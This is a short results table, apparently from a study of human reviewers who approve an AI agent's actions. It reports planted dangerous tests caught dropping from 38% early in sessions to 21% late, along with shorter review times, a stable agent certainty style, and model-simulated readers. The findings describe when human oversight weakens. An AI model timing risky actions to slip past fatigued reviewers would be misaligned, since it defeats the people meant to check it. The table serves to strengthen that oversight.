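| Planted tests | 100 early in sessions, 100 late | Caught: 38% early, 21% late. Harmless denied: 3% for both. d′: 1.6 to 1.1. | **Alarm:** people are getting worse at spotting danger. Try a break after 40 prompts, then test again. |
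| Review time | Median for real prompts | 14 seconds early, 6 seconds late | Consistent with the fall in planted tests caught. |
| Agent's style | The same 50 actions at the start and end of the period | Average certainty score: 61, then 62 out of 100 | No clear drift. |
| Simulated readers | Three models, 12 draft wordings | All three ranked the new wording first, but it didn't raise people's d′ | Use the models to find missing facts, not to choose the wording. |
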